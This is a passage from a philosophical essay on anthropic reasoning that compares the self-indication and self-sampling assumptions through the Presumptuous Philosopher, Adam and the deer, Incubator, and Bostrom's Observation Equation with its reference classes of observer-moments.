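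Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists who value simplicity want few independent assumptions and adjustable parameters. They don't object to large amounts of matter or space, and cosmologists show no preference for small universes. The analogy is also weak because we distrust the larger promise on the grounds that few strangers could pay ten million dollars and a swindler has good reason to promise it, and we have no similar grounds for distrusting a theory that posits a large universe. Finally, Bostrom and Ćirković point out, as Monton does, that Olum has changed the case, which stipulates that the theories are equally plausible before anyone considers the number of observers. If theories can be equally plausible in this way at all, we can ask what SIA implies when they are.

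Neal doubts that we know how to assign these priors. Suppose space is a sphere in the first theory and a torus (the shape of a ring doughnut) with a trillion times the volume in the second. It would be arbitrary to make the sphere a trillion times more probable in advance, but Neal thinks equal priors are just as arbitrary, because neither evolution nor experience has prepared us to judge the shape of the universe. Supporters of the sphere could also add a trillion separate universes of the same kind to their theory, giving it as many observers as its rival. The theory would be less elegant, but that would matter little against odds of a trillion to one. Neal concludes that the case gives no clear reason to reject SIA when the theories differ in size. But the extra universes are also a problem for SIA, because adding them is much like the crank's trick.

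### Presumptuous Philosopher II

Bostrom and Ćirković wrote a sequel to the thought experiment in which Olum's prior makes no difference. In 2200, the physicists are choosing between two new theories, T3 and T4. The universe is the same size on both theories, but the density of observers is a trillion times higher on T4. On both, civilisations are so rare that we should not expect to see another, yet the universe is so vast that it almost certainly contains many quintillions of them. Olum's penalty for size applies equally to both theories, so SIA gives T3 a probability of one in a trillion.

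The physicists offer the philosopher a bet in which they pay him $1,000 if their experiment favours T4 and he pays them $10,000 if it favours T3. The bet is worth taking for anyone whose credence in T3 is below 1/11. He gladly accepts, and loses when the experiment favours T3.

There was a one-in-a-million chance that the experiment would give a misleading result. The result was therefore a million times more probable on T3 than on T4, and the philosopher's new odds are

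$$\frac{P(T_3)}{P(T_4)} = 10^{-12} \times \frac{1}{10^{-6}} = 10^{-6}$$

The philosopher still thinks T3 has only one chance in a million, so he accepts the same bet on a second experiment. Bostrom and Ćirković say he is making a fool of himself. If he lost again, and the second experiment was independent and as reliable as the first, he would give T3 even odds.

| Stage | Odds of T3 to T4 | What he expects to gain from the next bet |
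|---|---|---|
| Before any experiment | 1 to a trillion | about $1,000 |
| After one result for T3 | 1 to a million | about $1,000 |
| After two results for T3 | 1 to 1 | a loss of $4,500 |

He would then refuse a third bet, having lost $20,000. He is stubborn, but he responds to evidence and updates correctly. Anyone who gave a theory one chance in a trillion should suspect the experiment before accepting the theory. The story also makes him look worse by having him lose. By his own calculation, he had only about a one-in-a-million chance of losing the first bet, almost all of it from the chance of a misleading result. The bets illustrate how confident SIA makes him, but they give no separate reason to think his starting odds were wrong.

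Olum could answer the sequel by penalising theories for the number of observers they predict instead of the size of the universe. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that this would only undo SIA and bring back the doomsday argument.

Neal has a better defence, which applies only when theories differ in the density of observers. He takes up an example that Leslie used against SIA. Marochnik (1983) proposed that Earth-like planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. Suppose that only one star in a hundred is in this region, and that it is equally plausible that such planets form everywhere. SIA favours this rival theory by a hundred to one because the rival predicts a hundred times as many observers.

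To check this, Neal imagines that about a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. The ones in our sun discover that there are people on Earth. If they don't know where in the galaxy the sun is, they should take this as evidence against Marochnik's theory, because their star was certain to have such a planet if the rival theory is true, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if Marochnik's is. Their odds become a hundred to one in favour of the rival theory, as SIA recommends for us. If they then learn that the sun is in Marochnik's special region, where both theories predict planets, their odds return to even. A human who accepts SIA also ends up with even odds, while one who relies on SSA alone starts with even odds and ends up favouring Marochnik's theory by a hundred to one.

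In the sequel, the same reasoning would make the beings in the sun as confident of T4 as the philosopher is, by an ordinary inference from finding life at the one star they examined. Neal admits that this does not conclusively refute SSA. Star-dwellers who used SSA, with planet-dwellers in their reference class, would have favoured Marochnik's theory from the start, merely because it makes it less surprising that they live in a star, and so would agree with humans who use SSA. But the doomsday argument uses the same kind of reasoning, so anyone who rejects that argument has little reason to find the philosopher's conclusion absurd in the sequel. The defence doesn't help with T1 and T2, because a larger universe also contains more star-dwellers, who would face the philosopher's question themselves.

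Astronomers can already test a preference for dense populations to some extent. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) argues that SIA should lead us to expect a crowded universe, which appears to conflict with the absence of signs of other civilisations, though searches have covered only a small part of the sky. The paper infers that supporters of SIA need some process that suppresses observers, and takes this as tacit support for its own hypothesis of destructive infections. This resembles the philosopher's reasoning, since it uses SIA to support a process that nobody has detected. Seeing no other civilisations would not help to decide between T3 and T4, because both predict it.

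### Whether the confidence is absurd

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right, provided that the two theories are equally plausible beforehand. He uses the same argument as he did for God's Coin Toss. If large and small universes both existed, everyone would think they were probably in a large one, and he treats merely possible universes in the same way. This will not persuade anyone who rejected the argument in that case.

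A more troubling reply for Bostrom is that people who reject SIA become just as confident in other circumstances. Suppose Sleeping Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and a million times if it lands tails. A thirder who wakes is almost certain of tails, and returns to 1/2 on hearing that it is the first day. A halfer who uses SSA starts at 1/2 and becomes almost certain of heads on hearing the same news. Similarly, a philosopher who relied on SSA would wait for the experiment on T1 and T2, but she would become almost certain of T1 if she learned her birth rank among all observers. In the infinite case, she would have to give an infinite population a probability of zero if she knew that she was among the first trillion observers.

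The blog post *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) presents a direct counterpart to Bostrom's story. Humanity has established that it is alone in the universe and has removed every risk of early extinction. The two remaining theories differ only in how long the universe will last. T1 allows for 10<sup>24</sup> observers in total and T2 for 10<sup>36</sup>. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells the physicists to cancel their experiment, because we are so early in history that T1 is a trillion times more likely. If the two philosophers swapped places, neither would want to change the physicists' odds. The post concludes that the two stories together give no reason to prefer either principle. This seems right for SIA and the simplest form of SSA, but both could still be wrong.

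*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* adds a case in which SSA conflicts with evidence that scientists already have. Archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of humans very like us lived in prehistoric times. A philosopher tells them that their data must be wrong, because if so many people had lived before us, we would be unlikely to find ourselves living so late. Neal gives an odder example, the theory that all bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10<sup>21</sup> times as many bacteria as humans, so SSA lowers the odds on this theory by that factor, because if it were true, you would probably have been a bacterium. With SIA added, the number of bacteria doesn't affect the odds.

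*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* also tries to make the original philosopher's reasoning seem natural. We often accept that something improbable happened because it explains what we see now, and on this view our existence is evidence of the same kind. Suppose the universe would have become infinite a hundred years ago if, and only if, a poker game had produced many royal flushes. We should then believe that the game produced them. SIA does not make us similarly confident about a game that nobody has yet played, because our finding ourselves before the game cancels the boost SIA gives to hypotheses with more observers.

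This reasoning assumes that your existence is like the second of two cases. In the first, you find a blueberry, which is evidence that blueberries are common where you looked, but not that the universe is large. In the second, you think of one particular possible blueberry and then learn that it exists somewhere, which is evidence that there are many blueberries. The paper argues that your existence is like the second case because you would know that you existed wherever you were. Bostrom can reply, as he can to Hansen, that nobody picked you out in advance.

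The paper's most direct argument is meant to answer this reply. In its example, there are a googolplex of eggs (10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup>), and either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. If you hatch, you seem to have excellent evidence that they all did. This reasoning is clearly correct if everyone had a few seconds inside the egg to consider their chances. The paper argues that those seconds cannot matter, so the reasoning is also correct without them, and likewise in the philosopher's case. As with the sleeping subjects, Bostrom could answer that the seconds give each person an earlier point of view. But even without those seconds, the eggs exist whether or not they hatch, so one particular egg was yours and might have stayed closed. T1 includes nothing comparable to the unhatched eggs, so the last step, from the eggs to the philosopher, is the weakest.

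Some recent work still treats the philosopher's conclusion as a mistake to avoid. Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and wants to estimate how common life is. Her prior gives equal credence to each factor of ten in the probability that life arises on a suitable planet. Under Neal's rule, her existence alone makes her 99.9 per cent sure that this probability is above one in a thousand, and so almost certain that the Milky Way has many inhabited planets.

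To prevent this, they propose a rule called full indexical conditioning. It counts not only the probability that someone with Alice's memories exists, but also the probability that a random choice among all M observers would pick her. The first probability is proportional to M and the second is 1/M, so the number of observers cancels. If there are N suitable planets and each has a probability p of producing observers, the probability of Alice's evidence is proportional to

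$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

which is the probability that there are any observers at all. Alice's existence now counts only against values of p so low that the universe would probably be empty. This is the same conclusion that Bostrom reached by rejecting SIA, and it has the same cost. When Brewer and colleagues apply their rule to birth rank, the factor of 1/M remains, and they accept the doomsday shift.

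## Reference classes, observer-moments and Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom rejects SIA, but he doesn't want to be forced to accept the doomsday argument. His way of avoiding both depends on who belongs in the reference class.

### When the reference class matters

Often the choice of reference class makes no difference. In the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom returns to Dungeon and puts polar bears in ten of the ninety blue cells. You know you are not a bear, so you are in one of the other ninety cells, eighty of which are blue. Your credence that your cell is blue is therefore 80/90, whether or not bears belong to the class.

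According to Bostrom, the choice of reference class matters when rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. He shows this with a version of Incubator in which a black-bearded man always appears in Room 1, and something else appears in Room 2 if the coin lands heads. You learn that you are in Room 1. If the other thing is a white-bearded man, SSA lowers your credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. If it is a rock, your credence should stay at 1/2. You could never have wondered whether you were the rock, and a rock cannot bet or be wrong, so Bostrom's arguments for SSA don't apply to it.

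In Olum's harder version of the same problem, God creates ten humans if a coin lands heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are one of the humans. Under SSA, you should be about 99 per cent sure of heads if your reference class includes chimpanzees, and 50 per cent sure if it doesn't. Olum finds it strange that the answer should depend on the intellect of chimpanzees when you already know that you aren't one. Under SIA, the probability of heads is 50 per cent either way, by the same cancellation as in the doomsday argument.

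Bostrom thinks the reference class must include people who differ in many ways. In Leslie's example, a plan calls for three people of one sex to live in one century and five thousand of the other sex to live in another. You are female and don't know which sex was assigned to the large group. If everyone bets that their own sex was, five thousand people win and three lose. Bostrom takes this to show that men and women, and people of different centuries, can belong to the same class.

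He leaves other cases open, including chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people with brain damage, people who don't know how the experiment works, and people who could apply SSA but don't think of it. He also lists angels, superintelligent computers and posthumans, though he allows that perhaps no one is too intelligent to be included.

### Adam and the deer

A universal reference class, containing every observer who ever lives, would avoid the need to choose which observers to include. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) uses a thought experiment to show a drawback. Adam and Eve are the first two people, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They also have an infallible way of conceiving. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Ordinarily,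 the chance of this happening is about 1 in 10,000.

Suppose that 10 billion people will ever live if the couple have a child, and only these two if they don't. Under SSA, the probability of being one of the first two people is 1 if the deer comes and 2 in 10 billion if it does not. Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{deer} \mid \text{first two}) = \frac{10^{-4} \times 1}{10^{-4} \times 1 + (1 - 10^{-4}) \times \frac{2}{10^{10}}} \approx 0.999998$$

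so Adam can put his feet up and wait for the deer. In another version, the resolution concerns the top card of a pack that Adam has already shuffled, and the couple seem to control the past.

Bostrom denies that Adam has any such power. The resolution is a sign that the deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but it doesn't cause the deer to come. He also denies that the plan would have worked. Suppose that Adam and Eve really lived and never tried it. To judge what would have happened if they had, Bostrom follows the philosopher David Lewis and considers the possible world most like ours in which they did. That world has the same laws as ours and the same history up to that morning. A link between Adam's intentions and the movements of deer would require different laws, so almost certainly no deer comes. We can conclude this because we know that many people were born after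 Adam. Adam doesn't know this, so he is rational to expect the deer, but mistaken. Bostrom compares him to the ten prisoners in Dungeon who follow SSA and lose their bets because their cells are red.

This answers the charge of magic, but *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that Adam's expectation is itself unreasonable. If a theory implied that people who felt lucky should be 90 per cent confident of heads, the problem would be that this credence is wrong, not that it sometimes misled them. Likewise, Adam should not be confident that a deer will appear.

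Bostrom partly agrees. In the chapter *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he calls the advice to Adam "deeply counterintuitive" and admits that SSA could give us similar advice. He imagines a world government in 2100 that faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening. The government resolves to increase the total number of humans enormously if the bursts occur. If we were certain that it would carry out the plan, and that all the new people would be in our reference class, SSA would tell us to expect the bursts not to happen. Bostrom adds that we should think it astronomically unlikely that we will ever be in this position. Milan Ćirković suggested that nobody could know enough about their circumstances for such cases to arise, but Bostrom suspects that realistic numbers would only make the strangeness harder to see.

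### Observer-moments

Bostrom's solution, in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, starts from the fact that you can be uncertain about the time as well as about who you are. An observer-moment is a brief time-segment of an observer. The strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) is the rule that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all observer-moments in its reference class.

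In Bostrom's first example, Mr. Amnesiac is the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. Posters in both rooms explain the arrangement. He has twice as many observer-moments in Room 1 as in Room 2, so at every moment his credence that he is in Room 1 should be 2/3. The result is the same whether each moment lasts five seconds or an hour, provided they are all equally long. Bostrom suggests measuring moments by the amount of experience they contain, so that a mind running on a faster computer would have more of them per hour, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

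The answer stays the same if two different men occupy the rooms, one for two hours and the other for one. Suppose each must bet every five minutes on which room he is in. Together they make 24 bets in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2, so their combined expected gain is zero only at odds of two to one.

Bostrom then adds times to Incubator. Each man spends an hour in the dark and an hour with the lights on, and for simplicity each hour counts as one observer-moment. Heads creates two men and so four observer-moments, while tails creates one man and so two. Either way, exactly one of these moments belongs to a man who knows that his beard is black. What should that man believe about how the coin landed?

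| Reference class of the man who sees his black beard | Probability of being at this moment on heads | Probability on tails | Resulting credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observer-moments | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Only moments that know they have a black beard | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

If everyone belongs to a single reference class, the man reaches the same answer as he did under SSA. Bostrom's alternative puts the moments in the dark in one class, the moments of knowing that one has a black beard in a second, and the moments of knowing that one has a white beard in a third. The man's credence in heads is then 1/2 in the dark and stays at 1/2 after he sees that his beard is black.

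These are the answers of the naive model, which Bostrom had rejected as incoherent. He still accepts that a man in the dark should give tails a credence of 2/3 on the supposition that his beard is black, but he now denies that the man must adopt this credence when the lights come on. Bayes's rule requires this only if the beard is the only relevant change. In the dark the man also knew "this is a moment of not knowing my beard colour", which is no longer true, and "this moment has a black beard" is now about a different moment. If the reference class depends on what kind of moment it is, these changes affect the probabilities. Bostrom claims only that they permit separate classes, so someone willing to accept the advice to Adam may go on using a single class.

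### The Observation Equation

Bostrom puts the theory into a formula, the Observation Equation. An observer-moment with evidence e should give a hypothesis h the credence

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \sum_{\sigma \in \Omega_h \cap \Omega_e} \frac{P(w_\sigma)}{|\Omega_\sigma \cap \Omega(w_\sigma)|}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- σ is a possible observer-moment.
- Ω<sub>e</sub> and Ω<sub>h</sub> are the sets of possible moments for which e and h are true. A hypothesis about the whole world, such as "the coin landed heads", is true for every moment in any world where it holds. The sum covers the moments that belong to both sets.
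- w<sub>σ</sub> is the possible world that contains σ, and P(w<sub>σ</sub>) is the prior probability of that world.
- Ω<sub>σ</sub> is the reference class of σ, including merely possible moments, and Ω(w<sub>σ</sub>) is the set of all moments in σ's world. The vertical bars count the moments that are in both, so the denominator is the number of class members in that world.
- γ is the same sum over every moment in Ω<sub>e</sub>, whether or not h is true for it. Dividing by γ makes the credences add up to 1.

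The blog post *Bostrom's observation equation* (2016) explains each term as the prior probability of "being" a particular observer-moment, found by splitting each world's probability equally among the members of the reference class in that world. The equation then works like an ordinary conditional probability. It divides the probability that you have this evidence and h is true by the probability that you have this evidence.

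In Incubator, each world has a prior of 1/2. If all observer-moments belong to one reference class, the man who sees his black beard contributes 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 on heads and 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 on tails. These terms add up to γ = 3/8, so his credence in heads is 1/8 ÷ 3/8 = 1/3. With separate classes, both terms are 1/2, γ is 1 and his credence in heads is 1/2.

Adam's problem disappears in the same way. People born later would know that the deer never came, so Adam can put them in a different class, and his credence in the deer stays at 1 in 10,000. The equation also doesn't support the Presumptuous Philosopher. Bostrom explains in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory Applied* that having more observers doesn't make a theory more probable if someone was already likely to have your evidence and about the same proportion of your class has it on both theories.

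### How wide the class should be

Even if narrowing the reference class removes the paradoxes, Bostrom rejects limiting it to the observer-moments that you cannot tell apart from your own. That would bring back the problem of freak observers. In his example, Blackbeards and Whitebeards, three people can see their own beards, and two equally probable theories replace the coin toss. Two of the three have black beards on T1, and only one does on T2. Your beard is black, which should favour T1.

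If the class contains only blackbeards, T1 contributes two terms of 1/2 ÷ 2 and T2 contributes one term of 1/2 ÷ 1. Both totals are 1/2, so your credence in T1 stays at 1/2. If the class contains all three people, T1 contributes two terms of 1/2 ÷ 3 and T2 contributes one such term. Your credence in T1 is then 2/3, as it should be. The choice of class matters here even though both theories predict three people, because they predict different numbers of blackbeards. Bostrom's earlier remark therefore needs a qualification, since the relevant number is how many people are in the class.

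The narrow class fails in general because every world that contains anyone with your evidence keeps its full prior probability, however rare such people are there. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, no measurement could then favour one theory over another. Widening the class to include moments only a little different from yours is enough to fix this. Most observers see values close to the true one, while the experiences of freak observers are scattered over all possibilities, so you can tell which theory makes your observation typical.

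The class must therefore be at least this wide, and anyone who rejects the advice to Adam must also make it narrower than the set of all observer-moments. Bostrom adds that irrelevant differences should not put two moments in separate classes. He considers choosing the rule that would make the largest expected fraction of its users right, but it is hard to say who is following the same rule, and calculating the fraction already requires credences. He suspects that the choice will always be partly subjective. Reasonable people can start with different priors about the world, and he sees no reason why they should not also use different reference classes.

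Bostrom treats this as an advantage, using the choice of reference class to judge how rigorous an argument is. The inference from the measured temperature of the background radiation works with a wide range of classes, whereas the doomsday argument needs a special one that a reasonable person may reject. This distinction is useful, but the comparison with priors is less reassuring. People with different priors often come to agree as evidence accumulates, but those with different reference classes can disagree about what the evidence supports, so more evidence may not bring them together.

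In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik objects that the reference class is arbitrary and corresponds to nothing physical, and he prefers Neal's rule, at least for small finite cases. Neal pointed out that adding SIA also makes the choice of class unimportant.

### Whether you may change your class

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that narrowing the reference class doesn't help, using an Adam who doesn't know who he is or what year it is. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the first human has enough to bring the total to 10 billion. If he rejects SIA, learning that he is the first human should favour no descendants by a factor of 10 billion. A voice then tells him that he is Adam, and God announces that he will give Adam a wife and billions of descendants unless twenty coins all land heads. The chance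 of twenty heads is about one in a million, but the factor of 10 billion outweighs this, so an Adam who rejects SIA should favour twenty heads by nearly 10,000 to one.

SIA cancels this shift, as it does in the doomsday argument. The paper credits Joseph Carlsmith and others with noticing that SIA therefore avoids such predictions about future events.

Bostrom's theory lets Adam change his reference class once he knows who he is. He can then give twenty heads its ordinary chance, but he must disregard what he correctly worked out a moment earlier. The paper objects that a similar proposal makes your credence in a large population drift upwards. Learning that you are late in history would prove that the population is large, while learning that you are early would leave your credence unchanged.

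The same thing happens in Incubator. A man in the dark gives a white beard a probability of 1/4. If his beard is white he will become certain of heads, and if it is black Bostrom allows him to stay at 1/2. His average future credence in heads is

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac58$$

although his credence now is only 1/2. A bookmaker could take advantage of this. While it is dark, the man will pay 66 pence for a ticket that pays £1 on tails, with his money back if his beard turns out to be white. If he then sees a black beard, he will sell the ticket back for 51 pence. He loses 15 pence if his beard is black and gains nothing if it is white.

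Bostrom defends the change of class by saying that the man has lost information as well as gained it. But anyone who learns something is no longer at a moment of not knowing it. The man also remembers being in the dark, and he knows that his beard was black then too. If this kind of loss were enough to justify a change of class, people could nearly always avoid updating as they had planned. Bostrom needs a reason to allow it here and not elsewhere. His main reason is that a single class leads to the advice to Adam. That will not persuade someone who thinks that SIA avoids the advice with less serious drawbacks.

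### Decisions instead of credences

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory replaces the question of what the man in Incubator should believe with the question of what he should do. Suppose each man in the dark can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. The men are in identical situations, so each can assume any other man will make the same choice. If they want to maximise their total winnings, they should pay up to 67 pence, because two men would win if the coin landed heads and only one would lose if it landed tails. If they care about average winnings, the number of men doesn't matter and they should pay up to 50 pence.

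Now the lights come on, and only a man who sees a black beard can buy a ticket. If he cares about the total, he should pay up to 50 pence. If he cares about the average, he should pay up to 33 pence, because on heads the other man wins nothing, which halves the average gain. The prices based on the total, before and after the lights come on, match the credences in heads under SIA, and those based on the average match the credences under SSA. Everyone can use the coin's known chance of 1/2 throughout and disagree only about what they value.

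This explains why betting arguments have failed to settle the dispute, since each side can choose whose winnings to count. But it doesn't determine what credence a man should have when he only wants to know how the coin landed. The physicists choosing between T1 and T2 face the same kind of question.

### Whether observers are special

Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that anthropic reasoning gives observers a role they don't need. If you hold a green ball that came from a group of either 3 or 5,000, the probability that it came from the larger group is 5000/5003, and the calculation is the same for people who don't know which group they belong to. Burock's main objection is that nobody has said how the ball, or the observer, was selected. If someone was bound to show you a wolf from the only pack in the forest, seeing it is no evidence about the size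 of the pack. Burock thinks our existence is like this, so the Presumptuous Philosopher has no evidence for T2. Olum and Hansen dispute that assumption, and the wolf example doesn't settle whether it is right.

Burock also denies that reference classes of observer-moments make sense, because private experiences cannot be identified from outside and counted. If we define observer-moments as physical states instead, ordinary physics can deal with them, and we could just as well reason from the number of ants. Burock adds that if the moments in a class are indistinguishable, their number should not matter.

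This last point misdescribes Bostrom's theory, because Blackbeards and Whitebeards shows that the class must include moments that people can tell apart. The principle is also doubtful. If a bag holds ninety-nine identical white marbles and one black one, the number of white marbles affects what you should expect to draw. Ants can be evidence like anything else we observe, but a person cannot be uncertain whether they are an ant. For the same reason, the rock in Room 2 makes no difference to the man in Room 1. This gives observers a special role without assuming anything about souls, but it doesn't tell us which observers belong in the class.
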